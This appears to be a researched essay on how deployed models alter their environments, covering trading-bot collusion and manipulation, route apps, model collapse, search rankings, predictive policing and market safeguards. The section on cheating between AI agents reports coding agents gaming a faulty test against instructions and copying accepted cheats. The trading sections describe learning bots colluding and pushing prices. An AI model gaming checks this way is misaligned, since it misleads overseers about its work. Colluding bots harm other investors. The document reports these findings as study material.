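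The argument is weaker for a bot that stops learning before its capital grows, because it keeps its old strategy and its larger pushes are only a side effect. But the firm may still be selecting among bots. Suppose it runs 20 and every month replaces the four least profitable with copies of the four most profitable. This resembles population-based training, with the firm doing the selection. Even if each bot trains only to forecast the next hour, the firm's selection favours anything that raised the month's profit, including a profitable push. This is only an analogy, since no published experiment has tested it in a trading firm.

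An obvious remedy for bad backtests is to train the bot in a simulator where prices react to its trades, but this could also let it learn which price moves it can profit from causing. A bot that trains on recorded prices can't learn to manipulate them, but it can't learn the cost of its own trades either. A firm that wants its bot to learn those costs without learning manipulation has to design the score carefully, for example by valuing shares at what the bot could sell them for and not at a price it has just raised.

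Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that people may be unable to fully specify an AI agent's objectives or to verify them from the outside. This seems too pessimistic for the simple learners above. Dou and colleagues removed one input and forced one unusual trade to find out how their programs sustained collusion, and did not have to interpret anything inside them. But they controlled every trader in the market, which no firm or regulator does.

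### Objections and replies

All the evidence on collusion and planning comes from simulations, which give the learners far more time than a real market would. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second during US trading hours, that is about 3 to 8,500 years, with the market's rules unchanged throughout. A firm could train its bot faster in a simulator, but the bot would learn to coordinate with simulated rivals, which may behave differently from real ones. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and a proof of concept.

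Goldstein replies that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That is true of these algorithms, but the main difference between the experiments and real trading is the surrounding market. Goldstein also argues, more persuasively, that no data exist on which traders use which algorithms, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that collusion isn't happening. Learning programs are certainly in use, since the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on the same general method of trial and error.

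Another objection is that rivals would compete the profit away. Suppose a third trader joins the two in the table above and notices that they are buying only 25 shares each. Its best response is to buy 25 as well. The price then rises by $7.50, and each trader makes $62.50, the same as three competing traders would earn. One newcomer therefore removes the gain from holding back, unless the other two can punish it or draw it into the arrangement.

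Dou and colleagues answer that firms have little reason to break up a profitable arrangement with a better algorithm, because the others would upgrade too and everyone would end up earning very little. This may hold for a few firms that expect to trade in the same market for years. It is less convincing for a newcomer, which has no share of the existing profit to lose and could earn money until the others caught up. For manipulation, the reply depends on how much money is available to bet against a bubble, which the planning study assumes is limited.

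A third group of objections is legal. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, points out that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues' own summary rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Brown asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. The criticism fits the "artificial stupidity" case well, since those learners had only become too cautious. It fits the price-trigger case less well, because those learners punished a defector at a cost to themselves, and the arrangement broke down when they no longer had access to the last price.

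Dou and colleagues define AI collusion by its result, which is higher profits than competition would allow. They treat the lack of an agreement as the problem, because antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent and would find little of either. Other investors would still face less liquid markets and less informative prices. Manipulation by a single firm may be easier to pursue, because a firm that has watched its bot repeatedly push a price up and sell to the traders who follow can hardly claim it didn't know. But existing rules don't cover every profitable way of moving a price. Manheim gives the example of Enron, an energy company that profited from the way electricity markets calculated prices. The owner of a power plant could time its maintenance to shift those prices in its favour, which Manheim describes as legal.

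## Cases outside finance, including small deployments with large effects

A bot's effect on a share price depends on how large its orders are relative to everyone else's. Some systems outside finance work similarly, but in others a model with very few users has a large effect.

### Route advice

Traffic is the case closest to trading. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a concert that ends while an accident is blocking part of the main road. A navigation app predicts that a smaller road will be faster, many drivers take it, and it fills up.

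Suppose 1,000 drivers leave at once. The main road takes 30 minutes. The back road takes 15 minutes when it is empty, and each car on it adds 3 seconds to everyone's trip. The app forecasts 15 minutes for the back road, so all the app's users take it, while everyone else stays on the main road.

| App's share of drivers | Cars on the back road | Actual time there | Time saved by all users together |
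|---|---|---|---|
| One driver | 1 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 100 | 20 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| 15% | 150 | 22.5 minutes | 1,125 minutes |
| 30% | 300 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 55 minutes | −20,000 minutes |

The total saving peaks at 150 cars and disappears at 300, much as the profit in the trading example peaked and then disappeared as the order grew. (In reality, the main road would also get faster as cars left it.)

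Eight hundred users is a tiny number for a navigation app but enough to jam this road. They would have no noticeable effect on traffic if they were spread across a large city.

An app with 80% of the drivers could avoid the jam by sending only some of them down the back road. That is harder for eight competing apps with 10% each. Each might correctly calculate that its own users add 5 minutes, forecast a 20-minute trip, and send them all that way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a traffic service has less effect on traffic once a competitor takes some of its users. But the total effect doesn't shrink if the competitor gives the same advice.

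In *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications* (2016), Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen modelled the Los Angeles road network with a growing share of drivers using navigation apps. Average travel times fell, but more traffic moved from highways to local streets in nearby towns. They assumed that drivers already had no reason to change routes, so the model couldn't show a sudden rush like the one in the table. Their results do show that route advice can help drivers on average while harming people who live along the new routes. A measure of forecasting error would not capture that harm.

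### Models trained on model-written text

People publish text written by language models, and developers train later models on it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeating this process can ruin the models, an outcome they called *model collapse*. When each model trained on the output of the one before, rare kinds of text disappeared first, and after enough generations the output looked little like the original data.

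A bell curve shows how this can happen. Suppose somebody fits a curve to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from it, fits another curve to those, and so on. The standard fit makes the variance 1% too small on average, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average instead of the true one. After 69 rounds, about half the original variance is gone.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that this depends on discarding the original data. Suppose the aim is only to estimate an average. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of squared error as the first, so after ten generations the error is ten times as large. If each generation instead adds its data to everything collected before, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total and adds only a hundredth as much squared error. The total is then

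1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the original error, which stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

Keeping the original data limits the damage but doesn't always remove it. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that when a fixed share of the training data is model-made, even a small share can stop larger datasets from improving the model. For instance, if 1% of records are too high by 10 units on average, the overall average is too high by 0.1, however many records there are. These calculations leave out the people who choose which model-written text to publish and the developers who filter it, and both could reduce the error.

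The number of users matters here only because it affects how much of the training data is model-written. One person's model-written blog posts are a negligible part of the web. But a researcher with a single computer can make a model collapse by training it only on its own output, before anyone else has used it.

### The power of a platform

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's traffic example suggests measuring a firm by how much it can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define such a measure:

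P = the largest average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] that any action f can produce

Here z(u) is user u's current data, such as how long the user watches videos, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. "Dist" measures the difference between the two. The average covers all users, and f can be any action open to the firm, such as adopting a new ranking algorithm.

Competition reduces this power. If users are spread evenly among C similar firms, each firm reaches only 1/C of them. A firm that could change average viewing by 30 minutes a day as a monopolist could change it by only 3 minutes as one of ten equal firms. If the ten firms acted together, they would have the monopolist's power.

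When users can switch freely, two firms may be enough to eliminate this power. Suppose two identical lenders each set a minimum credit score, and applicants work to reach it. If one lender sets a higher minimum than it needs to avoid losses, applicants go to the other. Both end up setting the lowest minimum at which they don't lose money, and neither can make applicants do more to qualify. This result holds only if the services are perfect substitutes. Leaving a social network is harder, because a user's friends would have to leave too.

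Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm with little performative power (P) gains little from steering its users. The error of a model that only fits the current data is at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L again measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. This supports the claim that scale matters for a single firm, though many small firms can have a large effect together.

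### An experiment on search results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how much the order of results affects where people click. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this effect without Google's help in *An engine not a camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before the page appeared. Over five months, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, nearly all on Google.

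Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of about 44%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. Moving it down one place and adding shopping boxes and ads cut its clicks by 66%. The volunteers may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them personally, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

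To find out how much a search engine can affect another website, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues multiply the engine's effect on clicks by the share of the site's traffic that it controls. Suppose that 80% of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and that the site is one of the top two results for 70% of them. If a change in ranking costs the site 66% of those clicks in first place and slightly less in second, a cautious average is 53%. Google can then redirect

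0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic. An engine that sent the site only 5% of its visitors could redirect about 2% with exactly the same change.

The experiment also shows how a ranking can influence the evidence about its own quality. In every order tested, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Raw clicks, used as a measure of relevance, would therefore support whichever order the search engine had used. Google's order did contain real information, since its usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed there.

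### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, and teams of them often share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on whether agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

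When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of everyone's previous submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In live teams, a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its teammates to cheat, which could explain some of this gap. But the effect also appeared when Vaid chose what was in the file. One accepted cheat raised the share of agents who cheated from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%.

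The 44% is probably so high because team agents were also told, in one sentence, that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison, in which no agent had seen a cheat, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they read that sentence and 4 of 68 when they didn't.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each to see how far cheating could spread. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

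The planted cheater was only 0.4% of its network, but it supplied a sixth of the code each of its six neighbours saw. Adding thousands of agents elsewhere would not have reduced its influence on them. An average of a platform's power over all its users could hide an effect like this, which is strong locally and then spreads.

Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because it works as permission and because it shows them a method that passes the test. Rejection removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method in the file. Warnings from honest agents helped more, keeping cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%.

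The effect also varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

This kind of influence is harder to measure outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced each other.

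### Predictive policing

In predictive policing, a model uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Officers then record the crimes they find, and those records become part of the model's data. Because officers find more crimes where they spend more time, the new records can seem to confirm the model's decisions even if the model doesn't affect crime.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. A police department has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day, the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to patrol the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

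Suppose first that the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates. An officer who chose between them by tossing a coin would eventually find that the rates are equal. In the urn, however, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to B. When patrols are evenly split, B produces 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4%, which matches its share of the crime. But those records increase B's share of patrols, which increases its share of new records. When B receives 90% of patrols, it produces 90.8% of new records, so its share is still rising.

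This takes a long time when the crime rates are so similar. If each colour grew at its average rate from a single ball, B would receive 90% of the patrols only after about 35 billion recorded crimes. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter much more than the difference between 10% and 11%.

The runaway happens faster when the crime rates differ more and old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime, and gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first area had 56.7% of the estimated crime, but within 1,000 simulated days practically all patrols were going there.

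Residents' crime reports are a partial safeguard because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and patrol records count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. But this assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both areas. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation of Bogotá in which models predicted too few crime hotspots in districts where victims reported fewer crimes.

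### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If A receives 90% of patrols, the department drops 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in B. The expected number of records kept per day is then

A: 0.9 × 0.1 × crime rate in A
B: 0.1 × 0.9 × crime rate in B

The first two factors multiply to 0.09 in both cases, so the new records are proportional to the crime rates. The department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. It keeps all residents' reports, because they don't depend on where officers go.

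In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn settled near the right split. The correction also worked with PredPol, a commercial system, though the predictions remained noisy. The correction changes only the records that go into the system, so a department could apply it without access to the software's code.

The method works only if the department knows how likely it was to patrol each area and keeps patrolling all of them. If A receives every patrol, there are no records from B to give more weight to. The method also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in each area they patrol. If they search people more aggressively in A, they will record more crime per visit there, and the corrected data will still overstate crime in A relative to B.

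Even simple statistics can create this kind of feedback loop. In 300-day simulations of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found similar loops in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with high recorded crime. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it could become the worse choice later. The direction of the bias depends on a city's records. In the Baltimore simulations, predictive policing sometimes sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, whereas earlier studies of other cities had found a bias against minority neighbourhoods.

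### Share and control of the records

In the police model, even a small deployment can have substantial effects. The urn works the same way for a village as for a city because it depends only on the proportions of the two colours. A department with one officer still decides where every patrol goes, and therefore which crimes patrols can find.

In the urn model, crime rates stay fixed and only the records change. A navigation app changes the traffic itself, and a sensor on the back road would record the jam regardless of the app's forecast. So a model can change its data either by changing outcomes or by determining which outcomes get recorded, and these effects depend on different conditions.

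A model's effect on outcomes depends on its share of the system that produces them, and on how strongly people or machines respond to it. Measuring that share requires choosing the right system. A navigation app might advise few of a country's drivers but most of those leaving one concert. In the pneumonia example, the right system is one patient's care, and the hospital controlled nearly all of it.

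A model's control over records can matter even when the model changes no outcomes. The bank that overcharged one group could not have discovered this from its own records, even if the bank had been small. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a similar problem in radiology, where doctors come to rely on an AI system and confirm its suggestions, and the system then learns from those confirmations. If the doctors miss the same tumours as the system, even in a single clinic, its new training data will mark those scans as healthy.

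Small trading bots are safer partly because exchanges record every price, whoever trades. A bot with $10,000 therefore has data on what happened to shares it didn't buy, though not on the price it would have got for an order it never sent. If it learns only from its own trades, it may abandon a good strategy after a few unlucky losses and never correct the mistake, like the overcautious learning programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations.

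The amount of money or number of users behind a model is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to how much the model will change its environment. Before deployment, a developer should estimate the model's share of the traffic on a particular road, the transactions in a market or the decisions about a patient's care. The developer should also check whether anyone would record the outcome if the model made a different decision.

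## How firms and regulators limit the effect of trading models

Most limits on trading programs are older than AI agents. Firms cap how fast a program may trade and how much it may hold, brokers block orders that look like mistakes, and exchanges stop trading when prices move too far. Caps on orders are meant to limit price impact, caps on positions limit adoption share, and trading halts interrupt feedback.

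### How much trading AI agents do

Programs of all kinds handle more than half of US share trading, but official surveys don't measure how much of this trading is decided by learning models or AI agents, only how many firms use AI. The most recent is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the survey found 86% of firms had adopted AI but made limited use of it for autonomous trading. The Bank's 2024 report of the same name put adoption at 75%.

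Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the share of firms that use agents with different amounts of freedom:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. The last row therefore represents about two firms. According to the same report, fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself.

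These percentages can't be converted into an adoption share, because one large trading firm may send more orders than the other 99 firms together. But other evidence suggests that agents rarely trade on their own. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey of capital-markets firms in which nearly half had generative AI in production, again with limited autonomy.

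An agent that only does research can still make traders act more alike. If it gives 50 fund managers the same reason to sell, having each manager approve their own orders slows the selling but doesn't make their decisions independent.

### Caps on orders

A *participation cap* limits a program's orders to a set share of trading volume, so the program has to split large orders into smaller ones. With a 10% cap, the $100 million order in the earlier example takes a full day, because the stock trades $1 billion a day.

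How much a cap on buying speed helps depends on which account of price impact is right. In Almgren and colleagues' model, buying more slowly is much cheaper. Under the strict square-root law, speed doesn't affect the cost, so the cap helps mainly by giving people time to stop the order.

A cap also needs a sensible measure of volume. The algorithm that sold E-mini contracts in May 2010 based its selling rate on the previous minute's volume, which the panic had raised. A cap of 9% of ordinary daily volume, spread evenly over six and three-quarter hours, would have allowed about 7,500 contracts in 14 minutes, instead of the 35,000 the algorithm sold.

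US rules for companies that buy back their own shares do use ordinary volume. A company gains some protection against manipulation charges if, among other conditions, it keeps its daily purchases within 25% of the stock's average daily volume over the previous four weeks. This limit is generous, since in the example stock it allows purchases of $250 million a day, which would raise the price by about 100 bp. The rule covers only buybacks, so a trading firm has to choose its own participation cap.

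The *market access rule*, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires US brokers that send orders to an exchange to have automatic checks. These must reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. But the broker chooses the limits. Knight Capital was subject to this rule in 2012. It had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the faulty trades, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders, and the account ended up holding billions of dollars of shares.

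Controls can also stop only part of a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to an algorithm designed to sell it in slices over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. Slicing kept the damage far below what the full order would have caused, but it also split an absurdly large order into many smaller ones that each looked plausible.

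Price and size checks might not have stopped the 2010 sale, because the order was genuine and the algorithm sent it in small pieces.

### Caps on positions and staged growth

Position limits restrict how much a trader can hold, however slowly the trader bought it. In the United States, the CFTC limits speculative positions in 25 commodity futures contracts, including wheat, gold and crude oil. It adds together positions in accounts under common control, so a trader can't avoid a limit by opening more accounts. But thousands of unrelated traders who follow the same signal can together hold more than the limit while each stays below it.

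The European Union's technical standards for algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, combine position limits with staged growth. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must limit the algorithm's positions, the price, value and number of its orders, and the number of assets it trades and exchanges it uses. The firm can raise these limits as it learns how the algorithm behaves. The firm's system must block any order that would break one of its pre-trade limits.

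The standards let each firm set the numbers, and their stress tests mostly check the firm's own systems. A firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the peak message count and trading volume of the past six months. This would show whether the software keeps running, but not how other traders would respond if the firm's orders doubled. A firm could learn more about its own impact by randomising some of its orders at each stage, though it would still see only its own share of the trading on a signal that other firms may also be using.

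### Halts, price bands and kill switches

A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive between one round of selling and the next.

*Price bands* prevent US shares from trading too far from their average price over the past five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% in either direction for most of the day. If the best offer to sell stays at the lower band for 15 seconds, or the best bid stays at the upper band for that long, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. US regulators and exchanges created these bands after the May 2010 crash.

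Because the bands move with the price, they stop sudden jumps but not steady declines. A share that falls 1% every five minutes loses about 11% in an hour without coming near its lower band. Pausing individual shares can also disrupt trading in the funds that hold them. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders found it hard to value funds that held paused shares, and some funds briefly traded far below the value of their holdings.

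The United States also has market-wide halts, which the task force on the 1987 crash recommended. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day.

A halt doesn't remove anyone's reason to sell. A leveraged fund that has to sell $20 million of shares before a halt still has to sell them afterwards. The weekend before 19 October 1987 worked like a long halt, but portfolio insurers still had most of their selling to do, and the market crashed when trading resumed. In May 2010, by contrast, a five-second pause was enough for the E-mini to steady, perhaps because buyers needed only a moment to return.

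A *kill switch* stops one program or firm from trading, rather than halting a whole market. The EU standards require firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop the faulty program in 2012, and made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. Even an instant kill switch would have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought.

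Stopping the wrong programs could make a crash worse. In the earlier example with $60 billion under selling rules, $2.4 billion of selling lowered the price by 1%, and the feedback gain was 0.5. A kill switch that stops half of the selling under these rules reduces the gain to 0.25. If market makers' kill switches instead remove so many buy orders that $1.2 billion of selling lowers the price by 1%, the gain rises to 1.

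The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members raised another objection at the February meeting, asking whether a kill switch that shut down one system might also block payments across the financial system. Members come from finance, technology and universities, and speak for themselves, not for the Bank. They also discussed whether AI agents may act too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to work in the usual way. An automatic switch would be faster, but it would stop a system before anyone had checked which other services depended on it.

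For some higher-risk uses, members suggested designing circuit breakers in advance for the particular system, so that its designers could decide which functions to stop and which to keep running. Some members doubted that AI creates new risks beyond those of older trading algorithms. Others replied that AI systems may not always respond the same way to the same situation, and may operate at a different scale from older algorithms. If their responses do vary, a kill switch that worked in one test may not work in the next.

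### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, moved 5% from its previous close, share trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four days.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Trading time before the 5% halt | about 2 hours 12 minutes | about 12 minutes |
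| Trading time between reopening and the 7% halt | about 6 minutes | about 2 minutes |

On 7 January, China's stock market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. That evening, the securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker. It said the breaker had a "magnet effect", in which some investors sold early as the index approached a threshold, pushing it there faster. But it said the breaker was not the main cause of the falls.

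The incentive to sell early depends on how likely a halt is and how long it will last. Suppose the index has just reached the first threshold, almost a full day of trading remains, and prices then move at random with a daily volatility of 2.5%. The chance of reaching the next threshold before the close is roughly

chance = 2 × Φ(−gap / volatility)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. With China's gap of 2 percentage points, the chance is about 42%, even if nobody rushes to sell. Anyone who might need cash that day therefore has a good reason to sell immediately, and those sales raise the chance further. With the US gap of 6 points, the chance is about 2%, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

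Theory supports the regulator's explanation. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) shows that a market-wide halt can increase volatility and make prices more likely to reach the threshold. The timings in the table also fit, but panic could have sped up the selling even without a breaker. Investors had other reasons to sell, including weak manufacturing data, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The CSI 300 fell roughly another 10% by the end of January, when the breaker was no longer in force.

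The US market reached its 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, but never its 13% threshold. The S&P 500 ended two of those days down 9.5% and 12%. A second threshold 2 points beyond the first, like China's, would have closed the US market early on both days. The US exchanges reviewed the halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own system. The comparison suggests, but can't prove, that China's thresholds were too close together, because the two markets differed in other ways. In China, for example, individuals did most of the trading, and investors couldn't sell shares on the day they bought them.

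### The Bank of England's warnings

Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that trading agents might collude or amplify shocks, and said that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) listed greater use of AI in markets as one of four areas that could affect financial stability.

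On 15 October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present, but that herding and closer links between parts of the market could become risks (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in April 2026, pointing to its scenario analysis and planned tests of herding by AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In its letter to the committee, the Bank said that evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI (Bank of England, 2026).

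In June, Breeden asked whether markets might need safeguards that limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and said that keeping a person involved in every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 12 November 2026). Hall's 2025 statement concerned the risk at that time, so it is consistent with this warning. Hall had also raised the risks of collusion and amplified shocks in 2024.

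The FPC published its own assessment on 26 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI agents as more sophisticated than in July and says recent incidents show the difficulty of controlling "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter, the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also warns that agents could amplify market stress even if each works as intended.

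That policy depends on knowing how much authority firms have given their agents. The joint surveys have come out only about every two years since 2022, but Breeden expects that the use of agents in trading could change quickly. A firm could go from using agents for research to letting them trade long before the next survey.

### One large bot and many small ones

Most existing measures work better against one large bot than against many small ones:

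| Measure | One large bot | Many small bots with the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's check on order size | Stops oversized orders, but may miss slices | Little effect |
| Firm's participation cap | Slows the bot | Little effect |
| Firm's position limit or staged release | Limits the bot's total holdings | Little effect |
| Price band | Stops a sudden large move | Stops a sudden large move |
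| Market-wide halt | Rarely triggered by one bot | Acts only after a large fall |
| Firm's kill switch | Works if the firm reacts in time | Stops only that firm's bots |

A firm can cap one bot that buys $100 million of a stock. If 10,000 bots each buy $10,000 on the same signal, their combined impact is the same, but each would stay under almost any reasonable limit. The price band wouldn't stop them either. If the square-root law held far beyond the range of the data, a 5% move in the example stock would take $6.25 billion of buying, more than six days' trading volume.

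A cap on combined orders, like the one in Kohli's simulation, could cover the small bots, but somebody would have to see every firm's orders. EU regulators have part of what they would need, because trade reports there identify the algorithm responsible for a decision. But each firm uses its own codes, so the codes would not show that two firms had built their bots on the same foundation model.

Some effects would escape all six measures. Thousands of bots could cause a slow decline that never reaches a price band or a market-wide threshold. Learning programs could also collude by trading less, as in Dou and colleagues' simulation, so that prices move less than they would under competition. This would not trigger limits on large orders, large positions or sudden price moves, although collusion is one of the dangers Hall warned about in November.
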